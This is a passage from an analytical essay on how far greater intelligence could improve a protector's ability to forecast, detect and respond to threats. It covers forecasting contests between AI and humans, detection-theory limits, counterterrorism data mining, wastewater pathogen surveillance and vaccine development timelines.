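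It therefore matters why a threat is hard to predict. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses several natural hazards. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast hurricanes and droughts, which are weather, and solar storms, which come from turbulence on the Sun. For earthquakes, the slow movement of rock deep in the Earth may be chaotic, but errors in predicting it would probably take at least 100,000 years to grow much. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault, and better instruments might help with that. But the slow movement also interacts with the much faster breaking of rocks, so even very good instruments might not be enough to predict when an earthquake will happen.

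### Plans that need less prediction

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos makes intelligence less useful because people use predictions to plan. Critics replied that a planner can often find a plan that doesn't need the missing prediction. Heninger's own example supports the critics. He says professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so they mostly avoid the chaotic parts of the board. The 12-bounce limit on prediction still holds, but it doesn't determine how high a player can score.

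A lot of protective work already doesn't depend on predicting when a threat will arrive. Engineers can't say when the next big earthquake will come, but they can design buildings to survive it whenever it does. A smarter protector might find many more such precautions. They work if they are practical to leave in place permanently and cover the whole range of things that might happen. Evacuation doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody can keep a coast evacuated for an entire hurricane season. The protector needs to know which week the hurricane will arrive, so it still matters how far ahead it can predict.

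Probabilities help with some of the cases in between. Palmer describes how weather centers run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and count how many produce, say, a flood. Relief agencies used to wait for the disaster, but they now set a threshold beforehand and send supplies once the forecast probability passes it. If sending supplies costs $1 million and having them there in time would prevent $10 million of harm, sending them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. The agency will often be wrong about individual floods but still do much better than if it had waited.

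The critics also argued that a protector can control a system that it can't forecast. Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce, and measure and correct its position to within a tenth of a millimeter. The error would grow to half a millimeter by the next disk, and the next nudge would reduce it again. The player could keep the ball going for thousands of bounces without ever being able to predict more than about three bounces ahead. In general, if corrections come every τ units of time, the error only has to stay below Δ between corrections, so the requirement is δe^(λτ) < Δ. A player who can act twice as often can therefore manage with a much worse forecast.

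This reply is strong where the protector has fast equipment in the right place. Engineers keep the hot gas in experimental fusion reactors steady this way, although it is extremely turbulent and would escape almost immediately if left alone. But the benefit comes largely from the speed of the equipment, and a fairly simple controller may be enough. The reply is therefore better evidence that the protector can succeed than that returns to intelligence are high.

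Control is a much weaker option for large natural hazards. Nobody can alter the Sun's activity. AI Impacts calls the weather partly controllable, since aircraft can seed clouds, but says that the controllers would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew. Existing equipment is also far too weak to push a hurricane off its course. In principle, a tiny push at the right moment could be enough, but choosing it requires predicting its effects, and the same limit on how far ahead anyone can predict applies to those effects.

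Human affairs raise a different problem, because people notice when somebody is steering them and some resist. A protector that kept the peace by constantly correcting governments would also need a great deal of power over them. Goertzel's AI nanny would have that power, but most people would probably not want to grant it.

### The lowest error a forecaster can reach

AI Impacts suggests that chaos also limits predictions about people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain might soon stop doing what the original does. But AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable. Most office workers, for example, will go to work next Monday. We can learn very little from the chaos in a leader's neurons about whether a war can be predicted, so researchers have to look at how well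 forecasters do.

They often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance scores 0.09 if it doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, and lower scores are better. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

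An exactly right forecast removes only the second part. For an event with a true chance of 30%, the best possible expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while a forecast of 50% would get 0.25 on average. The 0.21 is irreducible error, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

Forecasters near this floor are also very hard to tell apart. Someone who says 25% instead of 30% has an expected score of 0.2125, only 0.0025 worse. Luck on a single question affects scores far more than that. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice the typical error from luck only after about 1,300 such questions.

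But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose there are 100 possible coups, each with a 30% chance as far as anyone can tell from the news. A forecaster with better sources might sort them into 50 with a 10% chance and 50 with a 50% chance. The floor then falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. Yan and Rahal argued that, in prediction generally, error that looks irreducible may be irreducible only with the present data.

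One of the best attempts to find the limit of prediction in practice is *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues. They gave 160 teams of researchers data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes for each family when the child was 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in two outcomes and about 5% in the other four. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

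The 160 teams used different methods and reached about the same accuracy, so the data were probably the problem. This seems like fairly strong evidence that more skill would have added little on this task. It is weaker evidence that the outcomes are unpredictable, because a few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning and the data couldn't include later events, such as a parent losing a job when the child was 14. The result probably also applies to a protector trying to predict years in advance which person will become violent. It applies less to forecasting what governments will do next month, because new information arrives every day.

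### AI against the best human forecasters

AI was well behind trained people in 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not meaningfully beat them at geopolitical forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters in a series of tournaments now called FutureEval. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

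| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in the latest season is almost no evidence that they were better than the bots. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Some individuals may still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. But professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

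Other contests gave similar results. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, led by one from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, which weakens the comparison because the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

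The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and bots. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI held five of the top ten places, though the contest wasn't over. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, but he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

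Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench isn't a good test of geopolitical skill. The institute behind ForecastBench treats questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites as the ones that need more judgment, but these include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which a sports database can help answer. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. A bot could do very well on a mixture of sports, weather and economic statistics without being much use for predicting the events with few precedents that a protector would want to know about.

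So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly held. No AI has a clear lead over the best people in these contests. We would expect this if both had reached the floor, but also if AI were improving steadily and happened to be passing the human level in 2026. The bot team gained almost 19 points in about a year, and the change since the spring is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784).

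The AI Futures Project argued that there is no reason to expect the floor on error to be exactly at the level of the best people. But the floor could be slightly below the best human error, in which case AI would pass people and stop improving soon afterward. That would be close enough to the prediction, since AI's lead would be too small to matter much.

The next few seasons should help to distinguish these possibilities. If the bots move several points ahead and stay there, people were not near the floor. If the score stays near zero for years while the same models keep improving at other things, a floor becomes much more likely. Averaging the human and AI forecasts would be another test, because if the average reliably beat both teams, neither could have been at the floor.

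Metaculus' *FutureEval* found that a good scaffold, the program that guides a model through its research, improved forecasting bots about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, though it couldn't raise a weaker model to the level of the best ones. Winning bots also used about 1.7 separate research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. This is only a correlation, and the people who added more sources may have been more careful in other ways. But it fits the idea that information and intelligence are complements in forecasting.

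### What market prices add

Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, the implied probability of the event is about 30%. These prices combine the views of many people with money at stake, so they are harder to beat than most individual forecasters.

ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price on many of its questions. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), examined how much the forecasters improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, so they would have done better to copy it. None was demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

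| Forecaster on ForecastBench's market questions | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Before they saw the market price, the plain AI models did barely better than someone who answered 50% to every question. Most of the skill in their final scores therefore came from the crowd that set the price. The superforecasters also had the price, and their notes show that they used it.

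Superforecasters and Cassi AI came closest of all the entries to beating the market price convincingly. Each would have passed an ordinary statistical test if nobody had tested the other 525. Dominus thinks it is fair to judge each as if it had been tested alone, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. If so, the market price wasn't as accurate as a forecast could be, and both the people and the AI found some information that it didn't reflect, though not a great deal, at least by this measure.

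*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Scott Alexander, 2026) reports more dramatic claims. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, and they may well be right, but founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it. A bot can also make money by reacting to news a few seconds before other traders, which wouldn't give a protector much extra warning of a war.

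Market prices also change as traders act on their forecasts. When a trader discovers a pattern and bets on it, the price shifts until the pattern is no longer profitable. If many companies run good AI forecasters, prices will come to reflect most of the information in their forecasts, which will make the market harder for each of them to beat. An AI could therefore stop beating the market while still getting better at forecasting. To find out whether it was improving, we would have to check whether prices were becoming more accurate.

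### Catastrophes are the hardest to score

All of this evidence comes from events that happen fairly often. A protector would care most about events that have never happened, such as an engineered pandemic that kills billions, and the score is almost no evidence of how well those can be predicted.

Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% per year. A forecaster who says 1% every year has an expected Brier score of 0.0099. One who says 0.1% understates the danger by a factor of ten but has an expected score of 0.00998, which is less than 1% worse. By the rough standard that required 1,300 questions earlier, it would take about 2,000 years to tell the two forecasters apart.

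Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens doesn't help much in estimating its risk either. The chance of a century without one is 37% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 90% if it is 0.1%. A century without a catastrophe would therefore favor the lower estimate by a factor of only about two and a half. Other scoring rules penalize overconfidence more heavily when the event happens, but a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody alive to apply them. A prediction market would also be a poor guide to the chance of human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

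Forecasters can try to get around this by breaking a catastrophe into steps that happen more often. For example, they could predict how many laboratory accidents will happen next year, how many will infect somebody, and how often such infections will spread. The forecasts for each step could be scored, which would give them a track record. But multiplying the steps together assumes that the forecaster has thought of all the important routes to disaster, and a mistake about how the steps are connected could make the answer wrong by a factor of ten without changing the score for any step.

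A good protector would make its own forecasts harder to score. If it warned that an attack was 80% likely and the police then stopped it, the forecast would score badly because no attack took place. A fair score would require judging what would have happened without the warning. That may be possible if the police find a finished bomb, but it is much harder if the plotters gave up.

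## How much can surveillance learn from what its sensors record?

A protector that fails to predict a threat may still detect it once it has begun, for example when a missile is in flight, a virus is spreading through a city or a group is buying ingredients for a bomb. In simple cases, mathematicians can calculate exactly how well anyone could detect a threat from what the sensors have recorded. A more intelligent analyst can't exceed that limit without more data.

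### Telling a threat from noise

Suppose a radar gives one number for each patch of sky. If the patch is empty, the numbers follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If it contains a missile, the curve has the same shape but is centered on 3. The curves overlap, so a reading of 2 could come from either. Any alarm threshold the protector chooses will therefore produce some false alarms and miss some missiles. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

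The best rule for raising an alarm uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a reading if there is a threat divided by its probability if there isn't. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that raising an alarm whenever this ratio passes a fixed level detects at least as many threats as any other rule with the same false-alarm rate. This result is known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma (Nikulin, *Neyman-Pearson lemma*), and *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) gives a formal proof. The rule works because the readings with the highest likelihood ratios catch the most threats per false alarm, so a protector who can tolerate only a fixed number of false alarms should respond to those readings first.

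In the radar example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% puts the alarm level at 3.09. A missile is about 118 times as likely as empty sky to produce a reading at that level, but only about 46% of missiles produce one that high. No analyst, however clever, can detect a larger share from one reading without raising more false alarms.

Averaging two readings with independent noise shrinks the noise by a factor of √2. The curves are then 4.24 standard deviations apart instead of 3, and the best possible detection rate rises sharply, to 87.5%.

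| False-alarm rate | Best detection rate, one reading | Two readings | Four readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 97% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 24% | 70% | 98.9% |
| 1 in a million | 4% | 30% | 89% |

Polyanskiy and Wu also prove that if the protector holds the rate of one kind of error steady, the rate of the other shrinks exponentially with the number of readings, a result called Stein's lemma. In the radar example, once there are many readings, each extra one divides that second rate by about 90. So an analyst who already uses the best rule can gain a huge amount from more data here, but nothing from more intelligence.

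Extra readings help less when they aren't independent. Ten cameras pointed at the same closed door, for example, are hardly better than one. If the same cloud disturbs both radar readings, so that their noise has a correlation of 0.5, the second reading raises the detection rate only to about 65%.

Processing the readings can't raise the limit either. Let W be the truth about the threat, X the recorded data, and Y anything that someone computes from X. The data processing inequality is

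I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Luccioli (2025), in *Information theory in Lean*, puts this in terms of detection: processing the data from two possible sources can't make the sources easier to tell apart. Software that sharpens a blurry photograph may help a person who would otherwise have overlooked something, but it only brings that person closer to the limit.

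The inequality also covers questions with more than two answers. Identifying one person among 1,024 equally likely suspects takes 10 bits of information (ten yes-or-no answers). If the records contain only 4 bits about who it is, a bound in Polyanskiy and Wu's book implies that no analyst can name the right person more than half the time.

Together, these results set a ceiling on what can be learned from any fixed set of data, but they don't show that real analysts are near it. The best rule requires knowing both bell curves exactly, and a protector often has to work out what a threat would look like. Intelligence and background knowledge can help a lot with that.

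### Rare threats and false alarms

People who plan mass murder are so rare that they are hard to find even with an excellent detector. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotters, and a detector is right 99.9% of the time about plotters and innocent people alike. It flags 999 of the plotters, but also 0.1% of everyone else, or about 8 million people. A flagged person therefore has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being a plotter.

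To reduce the false alarms to 1,000 worldwide, the protector would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 8 million. If the evidence about each person were like one reading from the radar, the best analyst would then catch about 15 of the 1,000 plotters. With two independent readings per person, the analyst would catch about 180, and with four, about 800.

The same detector does much better on a smaller group. If investigators already have reason to think that 1 in 100 people on a list is a plotter, about 91% of the people the detector flags from that list will be plotters.

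### Searching records for terrorists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several US agencies looked for ways to find terrorists by searching large databases for suspicious patterns. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper, of the Cato Institute think tank, argued that this wouldn't work.

One of their arguments is that investigating false alarms would take time away from real leads. Searching 300 million Americans with 99% accuracy would flag about 3 million people. Their other argument is that major terrorist attacks are too rare and too different from each other to provide patterns to learn, whereas banks can recognize credit card fraud because they have many thousands of examples every year. Searching for anything unusual instead would be even worse, because almost everyone is unusual in some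 way and terrorists could try to act normally.

Jonas and Harper give the example of Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, who searched for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism. His key criteria included ethnicity and religion. His list of 1,200 names included five September 11 hijackers. They count this as a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew who had attacked and how.

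Their point about hindsight seems right, but the error rate alone doesn't show that such a list is useless. There were 19 hijackers, so a random American had about a 1 in 16 million chance of being one. Someone on Asher's list had a 1 in 240 chance, about 65,000 times higher. The FBI could have looked into 1,200 people. Abbott Analytics (2010) makes a similar reply, quoting a data miner at the National Security Agency who expected to be wrong 99% of the time and thought this far better than guessing at random. We can't tell from Asher's list whether anyone could have been that accurate before the attack.

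Jonas and Harper recommend starting from known suspects and following their connections. In 2001, US agencies already suspected two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, and knew that they had entered the country. Both used their real names to get driver's licenses, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. Other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card with them or with each other. The FBI assigned the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never worked on a counterterrorism lead, and gave him 30 days to start.

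In this case the agencies did far less than their data allowed. They had enough information to find at least two of the plotters, but mostly failed to share or act on it. A smarter protector might well have done better, but so might an ordinary one that gave the case more attention.

Taipale (2007) answered some popular arguments against data mining and told the US Senate that counterterrorism needs predictive tools. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) mostly sided with Jonas and Harper. It concluded that data mining helps less against terrorism than against fraud, because so little is known about which patterns indicate a plot. The Noisy Channel's *nrc report data mining wont find the terrorists* (2008) relays the Council's stronger conclusion that automatically identifying terrorists is neither feasible nor desirable.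 But the same post points out that every technique produces false alarms, so data mining should be judged by whether it beats the alternatives. SecurityInfoWatch's *NRC* (2008) reports that the Council called for agencies to evaluate every such program before starting it and regularly afterward.

Jonas and Harper's argument about missing patterns is weaker for current AI, because they had in mind algorithms that learn from many past examples. A system that understands language can recognize a written plan to release a virus in a subway without having seen a similar plan before, just as a detective can. This brings it closer to the limit of what can be learned from the recorded data, but it won't help if the plotters never write the plan down.

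### How early can anyone detect an outbreak?

New viruses give a clearer example of how data limit detection, because they involve no deliberate attempt to look normal. Infected people shed the virus into sewage. A laboratory can sample wastewater, break up all the genetic material in it and sequence hundreds of millions of the fragments, producing sequences called reads. This method, called metagenomic sequencing, can find viruses that nobody was looking for, but only a tiny share of the reads come from any one virus.

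Rice (2024), in *NAO Cost Estimate*, works out when such a system would raise the alarm. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project on early warning of pandemics that is now called SecureBio Detection, published the model. It assumes that infections grow exponentially and that analysts recognize the virus once they have seen K reads from it. Leaving out a small correction for the time between samples, we can rearrange Rice's formula to give the share of the population that has ever had the virus by the time of detection:

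c = (r + β) K e^(r·d) / (n b)

Here r is the outbreak's growth rate, β is the rate at which people recover, and d is the delay between taking a sample and finishing the analysis. The number of reads per week is n, and b converts the share of people infected into the virus's share of the reads.

Doubling the number of reads halves c, so the system raises the alarm one doubling time earlier. If infections double every week, ten times as much sequencing brings detection forward by about 3.3 weeks, and another tenfold increase adds another 3.3 weeks. Warning time grows logarithmically with the amount of sequencing, much as the prediction horizon of a chaotic system grows with measurement precision.

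Skill at analysis helps mainly by lowering K. If present methods need 100 reads and a perfect analyst could recognize a dangerous virus from one, detection would come 6.6 doublings earlier, a large improvement of more than six weeks if infections double weekly. Better analysis of the reads could not achieve more than this, because even a perfect analyst needs at least one read from the virus. Detection also depends on luck, and Rice estimates that detecting the virus on time with 95% probability takes 1.5 to 3 times more sequencing than the formula suggests.

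If an outbreak doubles every week, a two-week delay means that the system needs four times as many reads to meet the same target. Sampling more often makes little difference. By Rice's formula, sampling once a week requires only about 4% more sequencing than sampling almost continuously, because a later sample is taken when the virus is more common.

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the real numbers by combining sequencing data from earlier studies with estimates of how many people had each virus at the time. Three American studies had suitable data on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The table gives the yearly cost of detecting a similar virus at one site if analysts need 100 reads.

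| Study that the estimate relies on | Cost to detect at 1% ever infected | Cost to detect at 0.01% ever infected |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Middle | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Highest cost | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

In a city of a million people, this is the difference between raising the alarm after 10,000 infections and after 100. The two targets are again 6.6 doublings apart.

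Just as important, the studies differ widely in how many reads they suggest are needed to detect the virus at 1%, from 430 million a week to 260 billion, even after adjusting for how many people were infected. Grimm and colleagues think that differences between sewers and between laboratory methods are major causes of this variation. Nobody can do much about how far sewage travels, but a protector could discover better ways to collect and prepare the samples. It might gain more from this than from any improvement in analyzing the reads.

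### Messages that reveal nothing

Data can also contain no information about what a protector wants to know. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s for messages encrypted with a one-time pad. The sender and receiver share a secret, completely random key that is at least as long as the message. The sender combines each letter of the message with one letter of the key, and they never use that key again.

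Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts six encrypted letters. One key would turn them into ATTACK, another would turn them into PICNIC, and the keys for all possible six-letter messages are equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore knows no more about the content than before the interception. In terms of the radar example, the two bell curves coincide, so even an infinitely intelligent analyst could only guess.

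This secrecy depends on using the pad properly. If the sender uses a key twice, the eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted message from the other, which cancels the key and leaves a combination of the two messages that may be possible to separate. The pad also doesn't hide who sent the message, when, or roughly how long it was, and the eavesdropper might steal the key or put a microphone in the room. Most everyday encryption relies on hard mathematical problems instead, so the intercepted data usually contain enough information to determine the message, and a clever enough attack might recover it.

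### Choosing what to measure

The discussion so far has treated the data as fixed. A protector that can choose what to record can raise the limit on what it can learn, and intelligence helps a great deal with that choice. Suppose it wants to find one person among 8 billion and can ask any yes-or-no question and get a truthful answer. Asking about one person at a time would take about 4 billion questions on average, while splitting the remaining people in half with each question would take only 33. The returns to intelligence still stop eventually, because no questioner can reliably find the person in fewer than 33 questions.

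Outbreak detection offers more practical choices. Two of the wastewater studies also used enrichment, in which a laboratory adds molecular probes that pick out the genetic material of about 40 known respiratory viruses. In the study with the lowest cost, enrichment cut the yearly cost of detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% from $1.98 million to $69,100. But someone has to choose the probes in advance, and Grimm and colleagues warn that enrichment may make an unexpected virus harder to detect.

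A laboratory could also sequence nasal swabs instead of wastewater. Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* compares the two on a budget of about $1 million a year for detecting obviously engineered versions of known viruses. According to *What’s your theory for why the status quo tends to be wastewater?*, swabs were about twice as sensitive for a virus that people shed like SARS-CoV-2. The swabs sometimes include a sample from one of the first people infected, while wastewater probably dilutes the earliest cases too much to detect. The factor of two is approximate because the simulation's inputs are rough.

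*Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* (Grimm and Bradshaw, 2024) also suggests that sequencing swabs collected outside hospitals could provide reliable early detection. But no analysis of the swabs could reveal an outbreak on a day when nobody in the sample has the virus. If 1 person in 10,000 has it and a program swabs 200 people a day, that happens on 98% of days.

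Better analysis could also get more from existing data. *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025) explains that standard methods compare each sequenced fragment with known genomes, so they may miss new variants that differ too much from them. One possible improvement is *METAGENE-1* (2025), an AI model for pandemic monitoring trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (letters of genetic code) from wastewater.

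### Combining sources and following up alarms

Weak clues can add up quickly. In a hypothetical case from Jonas and Harper, an informant in Europe knows that a man visited Afghanistan in June 2001, business records in Texas show that he took scuba lessons, and a computer captured in Pakistan contains a plan to have divers mine cruise ships. Each fact alone would justify little, but together they give investigators a good reason to look at him.

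When clues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If three such clues are each 100 times as common among plotters as among other people, together they multiply the odds by a million, which raises someone's chance of being a plotter from 1 in 8 million to about 1 in 9. It is hard to find the right three facts among billions of records in different languages and formats, and to decide whether they are independent. This seems like one of the areas where a more intelligent protector would have the biggest advantage over present agencies.

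Following up alarms can help just as much. If a second test is also right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it reduces the 8 million false alarms to about 8,000. A third reduces them to about 8, and the protector still catches 997 of the 1,000 plotters. But the mistakes often won't be independent. Every test that relies on purchases and reading habits might flag a chemistry teacher who buys chemicals and reads about explosives for work. A useful follow-up would collect new information, for example by asking the school what the teacher is working on.

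AI could make these follow-ups much cheaper than they were in 2006. If each one takes an hour, checking 8 million people once would take 4,000 officers about a year. If the detector made 8 million new mistakes every day, checking them all would take about 1.5 million officers. It is hard to imagine employing that many people, but AI could perhaps do the work. Innocent people would still bear the burden of being investigated, even if the investigations were quick and polite.

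### Would watching everyone remove the ceiling?

Total coverage, such as Bostrom's proposal to have everyone wear cameras and microphones, would greatly raise the limit on what surveillance could learn about plots that require physical work. Someone who builds a bomb or grows a pathogen has to do hundreds of things, and each gives the protector another reading. By Stein's lemma, detection errors could become extremely small if enough of those readings were independent and differed from the readings innocent people produce.

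That condition fails when a plotter's work looks the same as legitimate work. A scientist who plans to release a virus might do exactly what a vaccine researcher does until the last day. Until then, every observation of the work has a likelihood ratio of 1, so collecting more doesn't help. The protector might find a difference elsewhere, such as in private conversations, but a scientist who works alone may never talk about the plan.

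People can also hide their intentions. In 2008, the National Research Council found no scientific consensus that technologies meant to detect hostile intent from behavior were ready for use. The task may still be possible, because a person who has decided to kill presumably differs in some way from one who hasn't, and better sensors might detect the difference.

Intentions that nobody has formed yet are a harder limit, because sensors have nothing to record. A protector could still estimate how likely someone is to form one, but 160 teams tried to predict American children's lives and did poorly, which suggests that such estimates would be too weak to single anyone out.

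The time between the first sign of a threat and the harm matters most in these cases. A plotter who needs two years to build a laboratory would give a protector with total coverage plenty of warning. A scientist who already has a dangerous virus in the freezer and suddenly decides to release it might give only a few hours' warning.

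## What stays slow once the right response is known?

Once a protector has found a threat and worked out how to respond, someone still has to carry out the response, for example by manufacturing a vaccine or intercepting a missile. The benefit of greater intelligence at this stage depends on the extent to which better planning can make up for a shortage of physical resources, and on whether the protector had time to prepare.

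### A model with a ceiling

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, points out that even an infinitely smart baseball player couldn't reach every ball. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn this idea into a formula for economic output:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, P is physical input (such as machines and manual work) and I is intelligence. The weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets how important physical input is, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and Y approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/ρ)·P as I grows.

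For example, if τ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and P = 1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2I/(1 + I). Output is 1.00 when I is 1, 1.82 when I is 10 and 1.98 when I is 100, and it stays below 2 however large I becomes. Doubling the physical input, P, when I is 100 would raise output to 3.92.

The ceiling can be much higher than this. Kording and Marinescu's own baseline has ρ = −0.67 and τ = 0.2, and they also try a positive ρ.

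| Intelligence | ρ = −1, τ = 0.5 | ρ = −0.67, τ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.25, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 8.7 | 56 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 11.2 | No limit |

Nobody has measured ρ directly for physical and intelligence inputs. Kording and Marinescu take their value for ρ from estimates of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with machines, and they chose τ for illustration. The model therefore shows how a ceiling could arise, but it is weak evidence that one exists or of how high it would be.

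They also cite some indirect evidence. Even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, although computing power was growing exponentially. American workers surveyed in late 2024 reported time savings from AI that averaged about 1.4% of working hours across all workers, including those who didn't use it. This evidence is consistent with a physical bottleneck, but also with slow adoption, and the AI of 2024 was far weaker than today's.

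Kording and Marinescu built the model to study wages and output, so applying it to defense requires several more assumptions. Protection must be an amount that can keep growing, such as the number of missiles a country can stop, and it must double when both inputs double. The model also treats all physical means as a single quantity, although spare trucks can't replace a missing vaccine factory. Most importantly, it includes no opponent, and it holds P fixed while intelligence grows.

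### When thinking is only part of the delay

In an emergency, the protector may care less about how much it can produce than about how soon. Suppose a response takes 100 days, of which 20 are analysis and decisions and 80 are physical work. If the thinking becomes k times as fast, the response takes

T = 80 + 20/k days

Suppose a response takes 100 days, 20 for thinking and 80 for physical work. Thinking ten times as fast would shorten it to 82 days. Instant thinking would shorten it to 80 days, which makes the response only 1.25 times as fast. Halving the time spent on physical work would shorten it to 60 days.

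But a small gain in speed can prevent a lot of harm. If the number of infections in an epidemic doubles every week, it grows about sevenfold in 20 days, so responding 20 days sooner means dealing with an outbreak about one-seventh the size. The benefit is still limited, because no amount of thinking can save more than those 20 days, but it is much larger than one would expect from the figure of 1.25.

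The calculation also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies began mass-producing vaccines before the trials had finished, knowing they would have to discard the doses if the vaccines failed. That saved months without making any single step faster. A good planner could find more of these overlaps, but once every step starts as early as it can, the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order.

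### Making a vaccine

Scientists in China published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on January 11, 2020. Moderna had designed its vaccine two days later, and US regulators authorized the vaccine 342 days after the genome's publication.

| Step | Days | What faster thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 2 | Nearly all of it |
| Make and check the first doses, and get permission to test them on people | 63 | Planning and paperwork, but not the time it takes to make the doses |
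| Early trials, up to the start of the large trial | 133 | Choice of dose and gaps between trials, but not the immune system's response |
| Large trial and official review | 144 | Analysis and review, but not the wait for infections |

A superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have cut the total from 342 days to 340. That two-day saving understates what intelligence contributed, because the design was so quick only after years of earlier work. Researchers had learned from related viruses how to hold the key protein in the right shape, and Moderna had spent about a decade developing vaccines and drugs based on mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. If nobody had done that work, a smarter designer might have saved years.

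Biology accounts for much of the time in the large trial. About 30,000 volunteers received two injections 28 days apart, and Moderna's main result counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second. Illnesses in a volunteer's first six weeks therefore did not count.

The company then had to wait for people to fall ill. Its final analysis used 196 cases, of which 185 were among the roughly 15,000 people who had received a placebo. Those 185 cases would have taken about five weeks to appear if 1% of the placebo group had fallen ill each month, and about a year at 0.1% a month. A smart planner could run the trial where the virus was spreading fastest, but it couldn't learn whether a vaccine worked from volunteers who were never exposed to the virus.

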